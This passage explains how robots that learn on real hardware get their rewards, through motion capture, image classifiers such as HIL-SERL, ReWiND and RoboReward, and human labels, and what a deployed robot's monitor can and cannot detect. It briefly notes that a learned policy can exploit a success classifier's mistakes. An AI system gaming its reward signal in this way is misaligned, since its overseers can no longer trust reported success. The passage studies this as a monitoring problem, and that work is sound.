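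Some success tests don't need the object's position. In 2016, Levine and colleagues at Google collected about 800,000 grasp attempts with a group of real robot arms and used software to label them automatically. The software counted a grasp as successful if the fingers stayed more than a centimetre apart after closing. This test missed thin objects, so the arm also dropped anything it had picked up back into the bin, and the software compared camera images from before and after the drop. The finger test can run during the episode, but the drop test works only after the arm has let go. The drop test is therefore useful for training, but it can't help the robot decide whether to carry an object somewhere.

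### Three ways to measure the reward on hardware

Robots that learn outside simulation need a reward that is available on real hardware. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), for example, a real four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes. When the robot's own sensors aren't enough to determine the reward, engineers can add instruments, train a classifier on images, or ask a person.

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur directly on hardware. Software calculated the reward from the robot's position, which a motion-capture system measured with fixed cameras. The robot learned to walk in about two hours.

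Motion capture is accurate but works only where the cameras are. For their indoor tests, Seo and colleagues and Kong and colleagues each measured true velocities with ten Vicon cameras recording 200 times a second. Outdoors, Kong's team had to use a lidar system that gave positions ten times a second. They found velocities from real recordings too noisy to train on directly. One reason is that calculating velocity from successive positions magnifies the position errors, as with jerk. If each position is off by 2 centimetres and the positions are 0.1 seconds apart, the typical velocity error is √2 × 0.02/0.1 ≈ 0.28 metres per second, as large as the error from the Go1's filter during slips.

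A company can still use a motion-capture room to calibrate a monitor. It can compare the estimated score with the true one on dry, wet and soft floors, and use the differences to set the alarm threshold. The calibration applies only to surfaces like the ones tested.

**Classifiers and learned reward models.** For many tasks, a network can learn to recognise success in camera images. HIL-SERL, a method that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, trains a classifier to do this for each task, typically from about 200 images of success and 1,000 images of everything else. The team reported that these classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate. With this reward and human corrections, real robot arms learned to perform tasks such as inserting computer parts almost perfectly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

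A classifier that is highly accurate on single images can still report many false successes. If it wrongly reports success in 1% of images and checks 100 images during an attempt, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The policy can also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, so HIL-SERL collects extra examples of them to correct the classifier. A classifier whose training examples stay fixed when the camera angle changes doesn't get this correction.

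More recent models aim to cover many tasks with one network. ReWiND, which Jiahui Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, estimates from a video and a written instruction how much of a task the robot has completed. The network needs examples of failure as well as success to learn from. Collecting failures takes a lot of work, so the software plays parts of successful videos backwards instead. In a reversed video, a robot that had nearly placed a cup appears to take it away, and the network learns to lower its estimate. Training a real two-armed robot with this estimate as the reward improved its success rate about fivefold. But a reversed video doesn't show a cup tipping over or slipping, so a monitor would need to be trained on real failures too.

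RoboReward, which Tony Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, tests vision-language models as judges of real robot videos. None of the existing models did well across all tasks. The team trained its own model with 8 billion parameters, and real robots learned more from that model's rewards than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though rewards from people worked better still. The comparison measures how well the rewards train a policy. Training tolerates some random errors in the rewards, so the result gives little evidence about how often the model would overlook a dangerous failure.

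These models need only images and an instruction, so a deployed robot could run them. A success classifier recognises a result that is already visible, unlike the failure predictors trained on episode outcomes. It can stop an arm from starting the next step after a missed grasp, but it can't prevent the miss.

A person can judge results that are hard to define in code, such as whether a cloth lies neatly over a box. Asking about every attempt would take too long, so in 2019 Singh and colleagues developed a method that combines a person's judgments with a classifier. Engineers first supply a few dozen images of success. During training, the robot occasionally shows a person an image that the classifier rates as a likely success, and the person labels it. These labels correct the classifier where the policy is most likely to exploit it. Real robot arms learned to drape a cloth, push a mug onto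 a coaster and put a book on a shelf in one to four hours.

A person is less useful for judging the walking reward. An observer can easily see that a robot has fallen or is limping, but not that its speed is off by 0.3 metres per second. In the field, an owner's label for a fall comes too late to prevent it.

### What a fielded robot could monitor

A walking robot can reliably compute the terms for turning, rolling and pitching, joint torque and changes in the joint targets. It can add joint motion if it smooths the measurements, and forward speed when its feet grip. The training weights are a poor way to combine them, though. If a worn knee doubles the torque at one joint from 20 to 40 newton-metres, the paper's torque penalty grows by

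0.00002 × (40² − 20²) = 0.024 points per second

That is less than 2% of the 1.5 points for perfect tracking, so the total would hardly change. A monitor that compares each joint's torque with its own normal range would easily detect the fault.

The training reward can also give a high score to a robot that has fallen. Rudin and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the robot's body touched anything, so the policy lost all its later rewards, and the reward needed no separate penalty for lying on the floor. On real hardware, the episode doesn't end. If the command is to stand still, a motionless robot on the floor has no speed or turning error and earns the full 1.5 points. If the command is to move straight ahead at 0.6 metres per second, it still earns 0.74 points, 0.24 for speed and 0.5 for turning. The settings that Modulabs reproduces include a large penalty for ending an episode early,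 but a monitor can apply it only if something detects the fall.

The robot's inertial sensors can detect most falls from its tilt. A robot that has sunk onto its belly may be level, so the monitor should also check whether the leg joints are folded. These checks only detect falls. Unusual torque, rapid rolling and signs of slipping are more useful for prediction because they can appear while the robot is still on its feet.

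Several failures would leave all these measurements normal until it was too late to prevent harm. A robot whose feet slide smoothly on ice can have steady rotation and ordinary joint motion. One that walks at the commanded speed towards a child or the edge of a loading dock scores very well until it hits the child or steps off the edge. The monitor would need a person detector and a terrain map to recognise these dangers, and the reward contains neither.

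The arm's joint speeds, torques and the gap between its fingers can reveal a jam or an empty gripper. A camera-based classifier can also check the result. But if the classifier has learned only what a cup on a shelf looks like, neither check will detect an arm that smoothly puts the wrong cup there.
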